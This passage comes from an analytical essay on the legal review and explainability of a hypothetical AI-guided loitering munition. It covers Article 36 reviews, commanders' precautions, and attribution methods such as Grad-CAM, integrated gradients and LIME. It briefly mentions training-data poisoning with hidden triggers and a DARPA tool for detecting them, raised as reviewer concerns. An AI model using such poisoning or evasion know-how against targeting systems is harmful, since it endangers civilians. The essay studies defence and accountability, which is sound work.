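The "remote possibility" standard also seems too strict. A guided bomb whose fins occasionally jam has more than a remote chance of landing somewhere unexpected, yet few lawyers would call it indiscriminate for that reason. Kwik and Van Engers accept that the law does not demand perfect accuracy and that an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. They call on states to consider what measurable standard of reliability opaque systems should meet, which suggests they do not think opacity alone makes a weapon unlawful.

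Their argument is much stronger as an argument about evidence. The lawyer has to decide before the munition is used in combat, and so has to rely on predictions. Buchan observes that a weapon may have an excellent test record in telling combatants from civilians, but without a sound technical explanation this may be "more luck than judgement". "Luck" is not quite the right word for 2,000 correct answers in 2,000 trials, but if the network relies on a spurious cue such as bare ground, that record is very little evidence of how it will perform where the cue appears without a radar. Without an explanation, the lawyer can rely on the record only for conditions that closely resemble the tests.

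So opacity alone does not put a weapon in breach of the ban. The reviewing state might still breach Article 36, which requires it to determine whether the weapon's use would be lawful. A state that approves the munition for use anywhere, based on trials in one desert, has not determined this for most of the places where its forces may go.

### Gathering the evidence

The manufacturer holds much of the information the lawyer needs. Goussac and Liivoja note that the companies that design a weapon may have extensive performance data, but that contracts and proprietary claims can prevent them from sharing it. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) recommend that governments address this before they buy, by publishing what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing protocols,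 and by ensuring that procurement authorities can test suppliers' claims independently. The contract matters most for the training records, because the force can run its own trials after delivery but cannot recreate a list of the photographs that the manufacturer used three years earlier.

Vestner and Rossi would leave the problem of predictability to verification and validation, in which engineers check that a system meets its specification and that it does its job in realistic conditions. They argue that the technical and legal assessments eventually merge, because someone has to translate the law into specifications. For example, setting the munition's threshold at 0.85 rather than 0.95 is partly a legal judgment about how many mistaken attacks are tolerable. If the lawyer never raises the question, an engineer will have made that judgment.

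For the munition, the lawyer's questions might run as follows.

| Question about the munition | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Which objects did the annotators label as radars, and did they see any civilian weather radars? | Documents on training data |
| In which landscapes, seasons and light did the photographers take the pictures, and how many pictures are synthetic? | Documents on training data |
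| Where did the pictures come from, and could an enemy have tampered with them? | Documents on training data |
| How often does a real radar in the intended desert score above 0.85? | Measured performance |
| How often do lorries, cranes and weather radars score above 0.85? | Measured performance |
| How do these rates change at dusk, in dust or under camouflage nets? | Measured performance |
| Can an enemy make a civilian vehicle score as a radar by altering its appearance? | Measured performance, from hostile tests |
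| Does the network respond to the antenna or to the ground around it? | Causal explanation |
| When the munition picked a wrong object in trials, what in the picture led to the high score, and has the repair removed that cause? | Causal explanation |
| Will the good results carry over to a landscape where nobody has tested it? | Causal explanation, or else a ban on use there |

The lawyer can get answers to most of these questions without knowing how the network works internally, though the answers may be expensive. The three causal questions are harder, but ordinary trials can help with them. Testers could photograph a radar parked on grass, then photograph a patch of bare ground after driving the radar off it. If the network scores the first picture high and the second low, it is probably not relying on the ground, at least in scenes like these. Engineers can also produce attribution maps,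 which are meant to show how much each part of a picture contributed to the score, but the lawyer would need evidence that the maps are accurate.

The main weakness of such trials is that someone must first suspect that the network might be using a particular cue, such as the colour of the sky or a watermark in one photographer's pictures. Kwik and Van Engers therefore recommend building in interpretability during development, when engineers can still find and correct what a network has learned wrongly. They don't expect a commander in the field to analyse the algorithm, and they think a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave is enough there.

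Few government lawyers could judge this evidence alone. Buchan thinks reviewers need a good grasp of the training process and the test results, which for AI means working closely with technical experts. He places a heavy burden on those experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot show that it is explainable, he would have the reviewer consider imposing strict conditions before refusing the weapon outright, so even he does not treat an explanation as essential.

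### Approval with conditions

Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances", so the lawyer can also approve a weapon with restrictions on its use. *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) describes reviews as a way to stop inherently unlawful weapons and to restrict others where they cannot comply with the law predictably and reliably. Such restrictions are ordinary practice for older weapons. Buchan cites *The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems* (Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, 2022) for the example of a mortar. A review may recommend that crews not use the mortar on targets close to civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk.

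Buchan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle armed with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in the conditions in which it did well. More generally, he suggests limiting opaque systems to defensive purposes or to stable, predictable environments, or requiring direct human control throughout.

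The lawyer might approve the autonomous munition for daylight use over open desert, with a search area of at most 20 square kilometres, a threshold no lower than 0.85, and a prior check that the area contains no weather station or building site. The force would write these limits into its operating procedures. If the lawyer concludes that even the normal use is unlawful, Goussac and Liivoja hold that this advice should override any other advice in favour of the weapon.

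Conditions on a weapon's use can address only the weaknesses that someone has found. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Kwik and Van Engers report that one of the main causes was a failure to look properly for the system's weaknesses during design, which left its operators unaware of them too. Conditions must also refer to things a commander can see, as "Do not use in snow" does. If the network sometimes gives high scores to a combination of shadow and texture that has no name and resembles nothing recognisable, no one can write a rule telling a commander to avoid it. The lawyer can only narrow the approval until such surprises become rare, which for some opaque weapons may leave too few permitted uses to justify buying them.

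### Retraining

The lawyer approves one set of weights, which the next battlefield update may replace. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium exercise in which participants considered an enemy who puts tyres on tanks so that sensors no longer recognise them. A force may have to update its software within hours to keep up, which raises the question of whether each update needs a new legal review.

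Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and lawyers generally agree that a modified weapon can be new. Boulanin says any modification that might change a weapon's capability and effect should trigger a review. A Belgian officer quoted on an ICRC blog asked for a review when a modification alters a weapon's function. Buchan requires a new review if the change is material. In his view, cyber-defence software modified to attack the enemy's networks needs one, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. He rejects the idea that states must review AI weapons continuously throughout their lives, a view he attributes to Australia's defence department and to Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders.

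Buchan's test works well when people can see what a change does, but with a neural network they often can't. Suppose the radar crews start covering their antennas with camouflage nets, and the force retrains the munition overnight with 500 pictures of netted radars. The munition still hunts radars, so its function is the same and Belgium's test would probably not require a review. But the training may have changed all 25 million weights, and the network may now give high scores to market stalls with cloth awnings. Nobody can discover this by comparing the old weights with the new ones, so the force has to test the network after every update to find out whether the change is material, even if a full review isn't necessary.

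At the first review, the lawyer could approve a fixed set of trials and a limit on each kind of error, and require the engineers to repeat the trials after each retraining, with extra pictures of civilian objects that resemble whatever they have added. An update that stayed within the limits could go into service the same day. The lawyer would review the munition again if an update exceeded a limit, if the engineers added a new class of target, or if the force wanted to use it outside the desert. Leaving the decision to officers at the front would be riskier. Buchan accepts that commanders can conduct reviews with their legal advisers, but he doubts that they would have the technical knowledge for complex AI.

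Testing before approval would not be enough for a munition that kept learning after launch, because its weights could change between the last trial and the attack. Kwik and Van Engers mention freezing the algorithm after development as one of the drawbacks a state may have to accept, and it is hard to see how a reviewer could approve such a munition without that step.

Buchan holds that a state must conduct a new review when its international obligations change, even if the weapon has not changed. If the rules that experts are now drafting turn out to be binding and require explainability, lawyers would have to review munitions already in storage again, and they would need the original training records to do so.

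## What commanders and operators need to know before an attack

Commanders learn the conditions set by the reviewing lawyer from the documents that come with the munition. Boothby's post for the Lieber Institute held that commanders may assume the weapons their state issues are lawful, within the limits set by the review and the instructions for use. So a commander need not repeat the review. But the duty to take precautions applies to each attack, and a commander cannot fulfil it without knowing a good deal about how the munition behaves.

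### What the duty requires a commander to know

Queguiner treats Article 57 of Additional Protocol I as the primary source for precautions in attack, and notes that it requires only feasible precautions. When Algeria joined the Protocol, it declared, according to the text reproduced by WIPO, that feasibility depends on the circumstances and on "the information and means available at the time". On this reading, a commander does not breach the duty just because nobody could explain the network. But a force should not be able to lower the standard by failing to give commanders its trial results.

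Commanders have a duty to verify targets. A commander who orders an air strike on a radar can usually look at a picture of that radar first. A commander who launches an autonomous munition at radars may never see the object it hits, and so has to verify a whole kind of object before launch. The commander therefore needs to know which objects the munition will attack. Knowing that its target label is "radar" isn't enough, because it will attack anything that keeps a score above 0.85 for ten frames, which may include some cranes.

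Attackers must also choose means that limit civilian harm, so they need to know the conditions in which each available weapon fails. If the munition performs poorly at dusk, the commander can wait until morning or use the advisory version.

The chance of a mistaken attack depends on what is in the area as well as on the munition's error rates. Suppose that in trials the munition would have attacked 90 per cent of the radars and one in 1,000 of the lorries. An area with one radar and 30 lorries would contain, on average, 0.9 radars and 0.03 lorries that the munition would attack, so about 97 per cent of those objects would be radars. Along a motorway with one radar and 900 lorries, both averages are 0.9, so the munition is about as likely to hit a lorry as the radar. If the radar has already left, any attack is a mistake. The commander therefore has to know what is in the area and how the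 area differs from the test conditions, since the error rates may not hold for other lorries or in other light.

Attackers must call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian, so the commander needs to know what can still be stopped, and until when. A radio link would let someone recall the munition, but *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, warns that constant observation and the need for immediate intervention give an enemy more ways to attack the system, for example by electronic warfare. The paper favours the way commanders already direct subordinates, by setting objectives and constraints in advance, and it lists mission parameters, risk thresholds and failsafe protocols as ways to shape what the machine does. Without a working link, only the time limit and the edge of the search area can end the munition's search, so the commander must be willing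 to accept any attack it might make before then.

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) sorts the practical means of control into limits on the weapon, limits on the environment of use, and interaction with the weapon during use. It quotes the chair of the Geneva talks, whose 2020 list of constraints resembles the limits in the later UN draft. A commander can impose such limits without an explanation of the system's scores, but it is harder to choose them well without one.

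### The operator's few seconds

The operator of the advisory version has to judge one object, but has much less time to do it. If the munition flies towards the object at 150 kilometres an hour and the network recognises it at 1 kilometre, the average that CSIS reported for Ukrainian drones in combat, the operator has 24 seconds before the munition arrives, less any delay in the video link. At 300 metres, the range of the earlier software, the operator would have 7 seconds. The munition could circle while the operator decides, but that gives the radar crew time to shoot it down or drive away.

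An operator can't study error rates in 24 seconds. It helps to have a picture clear enough to judge without the box, training in how common look-alikes appear from above, and a quick way to refuse. ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* notes that decision aids do not make decisions but directly and often significantly influence the people who do. Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making*, worry that the way these systems work makes it harder for people to exercise judgement. The picture matters because it can show the operator a reason to disagree with the system, such as a crane's hook, which a score of 0.88 alone cannot.

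*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) sets a higher standard for decision aids, requiring that users be able to understand both a result and the process that led to it, including how a system's layers work together. The paper describes this as highly challenging, with current explanation methods helping only to a certain extent. The standard is better suited to a staff officer who has a day to check a target marked on a satellite image than to someone watching live video.

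Boothby wants testers to check whether a system will reliably notify its operator when it is not operating as designed. Such a warning would help with a dirty lens or corrupted software. But he also points out that an AI system can perform a task incorrectly while working exactly as designed. The operator would get no such warning about a crane that scores 0.88, for example.

### Holland Michel on predicting and understanding

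A commander mainly needs to know what the munition will do and, to a lesser extent, why. Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (UNIDIR, September 2020) examines these two kinds of knowledge as predictability and understandability. According to the notice for UNIDIR's 2020 event *Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, at which Michel spoke, autonomous systems in combat should do what their operators expect, and for intelligible reasons.

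Holland Michel also distinguishes technical from operational predictability. In his example, an autonomous drone mapping a network of tunnels may be technically predictable and exceptionally reliable, but the people who send it in can't know exactly what it will do because they don't know what it will meet there. He considers this operational unpredictability inherent in all autonomous systems.

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood quotes the tunnel example in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) and replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels, and even of a simple program that always gives the same output for the same input. He thinks the test should be whether people can predict what a system will do given particular inputs. That is the right test for the network, but the commander has to predict an attack, and so also needs to know which inputs the network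 is likely to receive. Trials can show how the network responds to particular inputs, and reconnaissance can show which inputs to expect. A small, empty search area makes the attack more predictable without changing the network.

According to the summary *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, Holland Michel's study discusses the roles of predictability and understandability before, during and after a system's use. An engineer repairing a fault before deployment needs to understand its cause, while a commander choosing a search area may need only a good prediction of how the system will behave. The operator needs enough of both to know when to doubt a detection on the screen. An investigator after a mistaken strike already knows what happened and wants to know why. The study recommended research into what determines the appropriate level of each property,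 and standard measures for grading them. Six years later, states in Geneva were still asking what level was sufficient.

### Wood's case against relying on explanations

Wood thinks explanations are less useful to armed forces than many people assume. He starts with autonomous weapons that militaries have used for decades, such as missiles that home in on radar transmissions and guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Soldiers need to know when such a weapon will and won't work, and they can learn this in training without becoming engineers.

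For opaque systems, his answer depends on what people do after launch. If nobody supervises the weapon, he argues, explanations have "zero value during deployments", because nobody is there to read them. Reading them beforehand wouldn't help much either, because nobody can predict the angle, temperature and lighting under which the weapon will encounter each object. A list of everything that might affect its choices would be too long to use, and a shorter one would omit some combination that matters.

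Explanations might help a person who supervises the weapon or approves its targets, but Wood sees several dangers. An operator who has watched a system perform well may come to treat its explanations as justifications and fail to notice when one is wrong. A full explanation takes too long to read in combat and may require a computer scientist's training to understand. Commanders may also assume that anyone trained on one explainable system can operate another, or treat explainability as an ethical "check box". Wood would therefore give explanations mainly to the engineers who design systems and find faults in them.

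Wood thinks the people using a system need long familiarity with it. He compares an opaque weapon to a combat dog, whose handler cannot see into its mind but often knows when it is about to misbehave. An animal psychologist may know far more about dogs and still predict this one less well than its handler. Wood says he can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, but that a written description of them would be little use to a stranger. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, he adds that people can reasonably trust an opaque system as capable and reliable if it keeps working as intended under many varied test conditions. He still considers it impermissible to use a weapon that is "egregiously unpredictable".

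Wood's argument is strongest for the operator with 24 seconds. Experiments would have to show whether explanations make such operators more accurate or only more trusting, and the Australian Army Research Centre reported no evidence as yet that AI labels on images reduce error. Wood also has a good historical example in Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down after the ship's crew mistook it for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. He blames poor teamwork between people, machines and units, and doubts that opacity played any part. The case supports his claim that explainability is not enough, but it can't show that a force could do without explainability when a weapon relies on a neural network.

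Older weapons do not show this either. A radar-homing missile is predictable largely because people know the rule it follows. The engineers who wrote its manual had an explanation of its behavior, even if its users never ask for one.

The comparison with dogs is even weaker for this munition. A handler works with the same dog for years, while a loitering munition is destroyed in its only attack. Operators could become familiar with the network by watching thousands of recorded flights, but the next battlefield update might change its behavior without any visible sign, and what they had learned could then mislead them. Wood proposes dedicated handlers who work with a system from training through deployment. This would help, but it is hard to see how a force firing hundreds of munitions a week could provide them.

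### Why opacity makes limits hard to choose

Wood is right that an explanation can't help a commander once an unsupervised munition is in the air. But the commander's main decision comes before launch, when it helps to know how the network generally identifies targets. Suppose engineers discover that the munition identifies a vehicle as a target partly by the cleared, levelled ground around it. That is a reason to keep the munition away from building sites, quarries and desert airstrips, even if no one ever tested it in such places. The commander can act on this without knowing the angle at which the camera will see each lorry.

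Wood's own later work supports this reply. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, he and Andrew Rebera accept that opacity may make it impossible to set suitable limits on an autonomous weapon, because its users may not know what mistakes it could make, or why. They say explainability can help commanders judge which limits they need, and that anyone without the minimal understanding needed to set them should not deploy the system. The campaign group Article 36 also says that opacity makes it harder for users to understand a system and so to predict outcomes.

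Wood could answer that the engineers should turn their discovery into a rule, such as "keep away from building sites", and that the commander needs only the rule. That rule works at a building site, but to cover a quarry the engineers would have to word it more broadly, as "keep away from cleared, levelled ground", and they would then have practically told the commander the reason. The two sides are therefore closer than they seem. A commander has little use for an attribution map of each attack, but could make good use of one sentence about what the network relies on, provided that engineers can find that sentence and show that it is true.

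### A one-page statement of limits

Wood and Rebera argue that the default should be not to deploy an opaque system. One of their exceptions is a commander who faces so many threats at once that making every decision unaided would exhaust her judgment and lead to worse mistakes. A commander in that position has no time for a long trial report, so the force has to condense it beforehand. For the autonomous version of the munition, the result might look like this, with invented figures:

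| Item | Limit or warning |
|---|---|
| Software | Valid for this month's weights only. Discard after any update. |
| Target class | Truck-mounted air-defence radars with the antenna raised. The munition often misses radars with folded antennas. |
| Terrain | Open desert, in a search area of at most 20 square kilometres. No trials in towns, farmland or snow. |
| Weather and light | Full daylight and visibility of at least 5 kilometres. Do not launch in blowing dust. |
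| Nearby civilian objects | No homes, roads in regular use, weather stations or building sites in the search area or within 300 metres of it. |
| Known confusions | In trials, the munition would have attacked 1 in 5 civilian weather radars, 1 in 50 mobile cranes and 1 in 1,000 lorries. Cause unknown. |
| Time limit | Launch within 10 minutes of the last sighting of the radar. The search ends 15 minutes after launch. |
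| Stopping an attack | Recall by radio is possible until the dive begins. If the enemy is jamming, assume that it is not. |

Suppose that at eleven on a clear morning a reconnaissance drone photographs a radar with its antenna raised in a desert valley. The picture, now 6 minutes old, shows four parked lorries and no homes, roads or other vehicles within the 12 square kilometres the commander wants to search. All the conditions are met, and even if the munition examined all four lorries, the chance that it would attack one is about 1 in 250. The commander still has to weigh the expected harm against the value of destroying the radar, but can reasonably launch without knowing how the network recognises an antenna.

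The next morning, another radar appears in the valley. So does a truck with a tall steel mast, and its crew is drilling for water on levelled ground. Nobody tested a drilling rig, so its absence from the known confusions does not mean it is safe. The commander could draw the search area to exclude the rig, but the crew moves it from hole to hole during the day.

If the network responds to the flat panel of an antenna, the rig may be no more at risk than an ordinary lorry. If it responds to anything tall on a truck, the crane's rate of 1 in 50 is a better guide, and the risk may be higher still if it also relies on levelled ground. The commander can't tell from the page whether the risk to the drillers is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5. The lower risk might be acceptable to destroy a radar that is guiding missiles at aircraft, but the higher one hardly could be. The advisory version would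 let an operator see the mast and the crew and refuse the target, as long as the video link works. If the enemy is jamming the link, the commander should look for another weapon or wait until the drillers have gone.

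## How explanations of an image-recognition network are produced

The commander who found a drilling rig in the valley needed one sentence about what the network relies on, which only the engineers could provide, by experimenting on the network. Most methods produce an attribution map, but they compute it in different ways, so their maps explain different things about the same score of 0.88.

### Gradients and Grad-CAM

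Training involves computing how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The explanation method that needs the least computation adapts this calculation. An engineer holds the weights fixed and computes how the radar score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. This rate of change is called the gradient. For one picture, the munition's network yields 120,000 gradients, which the engineer displays as a map that is bright where a small change would affect the score most.

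A gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change in an input, so it can miss the input's overall influence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output also rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a map would show that x had no influence, although raising x from 0 produced the entire output. Similarly, if an antenna has already pushed the munition's score as high as it can go, making the panel slightly brighter doesn't change the score, so the panel stays dark on the map.

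*Grad-CAM* (2016) uses gradients deeper inside the network, at its last convolutional layer. This layer might hold 500 coarse grids of 7 by 7 cells, each grid recording where in the picture one learned pattern appeared. The software computes how strongly the radar score depends on each cell, then averages these values within each grid to get the grid's weight. It adds the grids together using those weights, sets any negative values to zero, and stretches the 7-by-7 heat map over the picture. On a patch of 200 by 200 pixels, each cell is nearly 30 pixels wide, so the map can highlight the top of the truck but not the edge of the antenna.

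MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, has been the main benchmark for radar target recognition for over 25 years. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, recounts that Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM on a network that was 97.6 per cent accurate on these images. They found that for six of the ten classes, the network relied on clutter, the radar echoes from the ground around the vehicle.

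A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, but not which features in those parts it responded to. Sharma (2026) points out in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* that a bright area over an aircraft's wing does not show whether the network responds to the wing's shape, its markings or something else that tends to accompany them. In the commander's case, a bright area over the antenna would not show whether the network needs a flat panel or just something tall.

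### Integrated gradients and the choice of comparison

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with the levelling-off problem by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline, a picture that stands for the absence of any evidence, and ends at the real picture. For pixel i,

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the network's score, x is the picture and x′ is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the baseline turns into the picture. For each pixel, the software computes the gradient at each step, averages the results and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. Between 20 and 300 steps are usually enough. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), so if a black image scores 0.02 as a radar, the attributions for the munition's picture add up to 0.86.

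A function of two inputs is small enough to work by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Let x₁ be 1 if the picture shows a truck and x₂ be 1 if it shows an antenna, with each 0 otherwise. The output is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Suppose the picture shows both and the baseline is an empty desert, (0, 0). Along the path from the baseline to the picture, both inputs equal α, so the output is max(0, 2α − 1). It stays at 0 until α reaches 0.5, after which the gradient for each input is 1. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5 over the whole path, and the truck and the antenna each receive an attribution of (1 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.5.

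If the baseline is instead (1, 0), a truck without an antenna, the truck is present along the whole path, so its attribution is (1 − 1) × 1 = 0. The output rises with x₂ from the start of the path, so the antenna's attribution is (1 − 0) × 1 = 1.

Both results are correct. The first explains why the picture scored higher than an empty desert, and the second explains why it scored higher than an ordinary truck. A commander worried about ordinary trucks needs the second result, while one worried about the drilling rig needs a third baseline, a truck with a mast where the antenna would be. Readers can't tell which comparison a map shows unless they know its baseline.

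For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline, because it shows no objects and scores close to zero. But the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, even if it affected the network's output. If the munition's network has learned to recognise the shadow of an antenna, the explanation could therefore miss it.

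The method's inventors justified it by its mathematical properties because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty map from a faulty network. They argued that theirs is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims. They prove that it is unique under different sets of assumptions, but neither these proofs nor the original argument establish which baseline an engineer should use.

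Sundararajan and colleagues also concede that attributions do not capture how inputs interact or what logic the network follows. In the two-input example, a unit that averaged its inputs would have the same attributions from the empty-desert baseline as the original unit, 0.5 for each input. But it would give a truck without an antenna half the full score, while the original unit gives it zero.

### Covering parts of the picture

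An engineer without access to the weights can use occlusion, which means covering part of the picture and running the network again. Moving a grey square of 20 by 20 pixels across the munition's patch takes 100 runs. If covering the antenna lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.30 and covering the wheels changes nothing, the score depends on the antenna area. Occlusion can miss a cue that has a substitute. If either the antenna or the levelled ground is enough for a high score, covering just one has little effect.

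In *RISE* (2018), Petsiuk, Das and Saenko cover many parts of the picture at once. Their software creates many random masks, runs the network on each masked picture and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the score high. A pixel is bright in the resulting map if the score tended to be high when that pixel was visible, so two cues that can replace each other are both partly highlighted. As *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) explains, the map is an estimate from a sample of masks, so two runs with too few masks may produce different maps.

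An object detector searches a whole camera frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a score. Covering part of the frame may move a box or make it disappear, so explaining a detector takes a further step. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) presents D-RISE, a method designed for this, in which the engineer picks one box to explain. For every masked frame, the software scores how closely each of the detector's new boxes matches the chosen one in position and class, and uses the highest score as the mask's weight. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) describes a scan on which a detector drew two boxes although only one contained a nodule. D-RISE was the only method in the comparison that could explain the false box separately. With the munition, an engineer could use D-RISE to explain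 only the box around a crane in a frame that also shows a real radar.

Researchers can also cover the same part of every picture in a collection. Shaya blanked out the vehicles in the MSTAR images, leaving only a frame of background 16 pixels wide, and trained networks on what remained. The networks still identified the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The background therefore contains a lot of information about which vehicle is present, but a network trained on complete pictures might not use it. Belloni and colleagues tested whether such a network did by removing the background from the pictures they gave it, and according to Shaya its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent. Some of that fall may have occurred because the network had probably not been trained on vehicles against a blank background.

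### LIME and Shapley values

LIME divides the picture into patches of similar colour and texture, perhaps a dozen. It creates several hundred variants with random patches hidden and runs the network on each. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the network's score based on which patches are visible, giving more emphasis to variants close to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation, for example 0.41 for the antenna and 0.22 for the ground. These weights describe the sum, which only approximates the network, and only for pictures like this one.

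Shapley values come from a method for sharing costs among the participants in a project. The software adds the patches to an empty picture one at a time, notes how much each one raises the score, and averages the results over every possible order. Suppose the munition's score is 0.05 with neither antenna nor ground visible, 0.40 with only the antenna, 0.25 with only the ground and 0.88 with both:

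antenna = ½ [(0.40 − 0.05) + (0.88 − 0.25)] = 0.49

ground = ½ [(0.25 − 0.05) + (0.88 − 0.40)] = 0.34

The two values add up to 0.83, the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.88.

With 12 patches there are about 479 million orders but only 4,096 combinations of visible patches, so a computer can calculate the values exactly. Thousands of single pixels have too many combinations for this, so engineers have to sample. Shaya reports that Li and colleagues used just three regions for MSTAR: the vehicle, its radar shadow and the clutter.

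Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to x₁, which sets it, while Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

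### Concepts, counterfactuals and prototypes

These methods all explain one picture at a time, but the commander wanted to know about the network in general. A concept test comes closer to describing the network as a whole. The engineers collect pictures that show levelled ground and others that do not, and record how the units in one layer respond to each. They find the direction in which the two sets of responses differ. Then they take many pictures of radars and check how often shifting the layer's responses slightly in that direction would raise the radar score. They might find that levelled ground raises the score for 70 per cent of the radar pictures.

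Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, object that such a test shows only that a concept correlates with the network's responses, not that the concept drives its decisions. That is slightly harsh, because the test does measure how the push changes the score. But the direction may stand for more than the concept. If all the pictures of levelled ground were taken at noon, it may partly stand for short shadows. Someone also has to think of the concept before it can be tested, as with the lawyer's field trials.

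A counterfactual image is a slightly edited version of the original picture that would have produced a different result. The munition would not have dived if the raw radar score had been just under 3.7 instead of 4.0, because the final score would then have been below 0.85. Software searches for an edit that lowers the score this far, perhaps by replacing parts of the radar with parts of a lorry. Engineers have to restrict the search to realistic edits, because the smallest change that works is often faint noise that means nothing to a person. A good counterfactual is easy to understand ("with the antenna folded, the munition would have flown on"), but it covers only one of many possible changes.

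Prototype networks have built-in explanations. During training, such a network stores small patches from the training pictures. It then measures how closely each part of a new picture resembles each stored patch, and computes the class score as a weighted sum of these similarities. The engineer sees pairs of patches, such as an antenna in the new picture beside one from a training picture. Concept bottleneck networks are similar, but they first score concepts that people have chosen, such as "antenna" or "wheels", and then compute the class from those scores.

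| Method | What engineers need | What they get | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The weights | Map of single pixels | Which pixels would alter the score most if they changed slightly? |
| Grad-CAM | The weights | Coarse heat map | Where did the network find patterns that raise the radar score? |
| Integrated gradients | The weights and a baseline | Pixel values that add up to the difference in score | Which pixels account for the difference from the baseline? |
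| Occlusion, RISE, D-RISE | Only the ability to run the network | Heat map, one per box with D-RISE | Which areas must stay visible for the score to stay high? |
| LIME | Only the ability to run the network | A weight for each patch | Which patches best predict the score in variants of this picture? |
| Shapley values | Only the ability to run the network | A share for each patch | How much does each patch add, averaged over all orders? |
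| Concept test | The weights and pictures of the concept | A percentage | Does this concept generally raise the radar score? |
| Counterfactual image | A way to make realistic edits | An edited picture | What change would have prevented the attack? |
| Prototype network | A network built for the purpose | Pairs of similar patches | Which training pictures does this object resemble? |

The second column matters to an armed force that buys its weapons, because the manufacturer may keep the network's weights secret. The force can still use occlusion, LIME and Shapley values in that case, as long as it can feed its own pictures into the network.

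### DARPA's programme

The US defence research agency DARPA launched a four-year programme on explainable AI in May 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the intended user as someone who depends on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who needs to know why software recommended an activity for investigation. The programme defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. The commander in the valley lacked information about the system's strengths and weaknesses and its future behaviour.

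DARPA pursued three strategies for making AI systems explainable. "Deep explanation" altered neural networks to learn features that were easier to explain, or trained a second network to generate explanations. "Interpretable models" replaced networks with more structured techniques. "Model induction" treated any system as a black box and experimented on it, as LIME does. Eleven teams developed techniques, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation, in which people did tasks with full, partial or no explanations, or with a conventional system.

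The teams built different kinds of tools. Charles River Analytics systematically added and removed concepts to build a causal model of what a network was doing. DARPA slides posted by the National Academies show a tool from Carnegie Mellon University for finding poisoned networks, in which someone has planted a hidden trigger that changes the output. The tool generates images that approximate possible triggers, and the user tests them on the network. A legal reviewer worried that an enemy had tampered with the munition's training images could use a similar tool.

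The programme ended in 2021, leaving a public software collection, XAITK, and a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) on what had succeeded and failed. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), from the Charles River team, wrote that it is impossible to directly understand how a deep network turns observations into actions in any reasonably complex agent, and that explanations need to be highly tailored to their scenario. If so, an explanation tool that works for one weapon's engineers may be of little use to another weapon's operators.

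### Rudin's case for interpretable models

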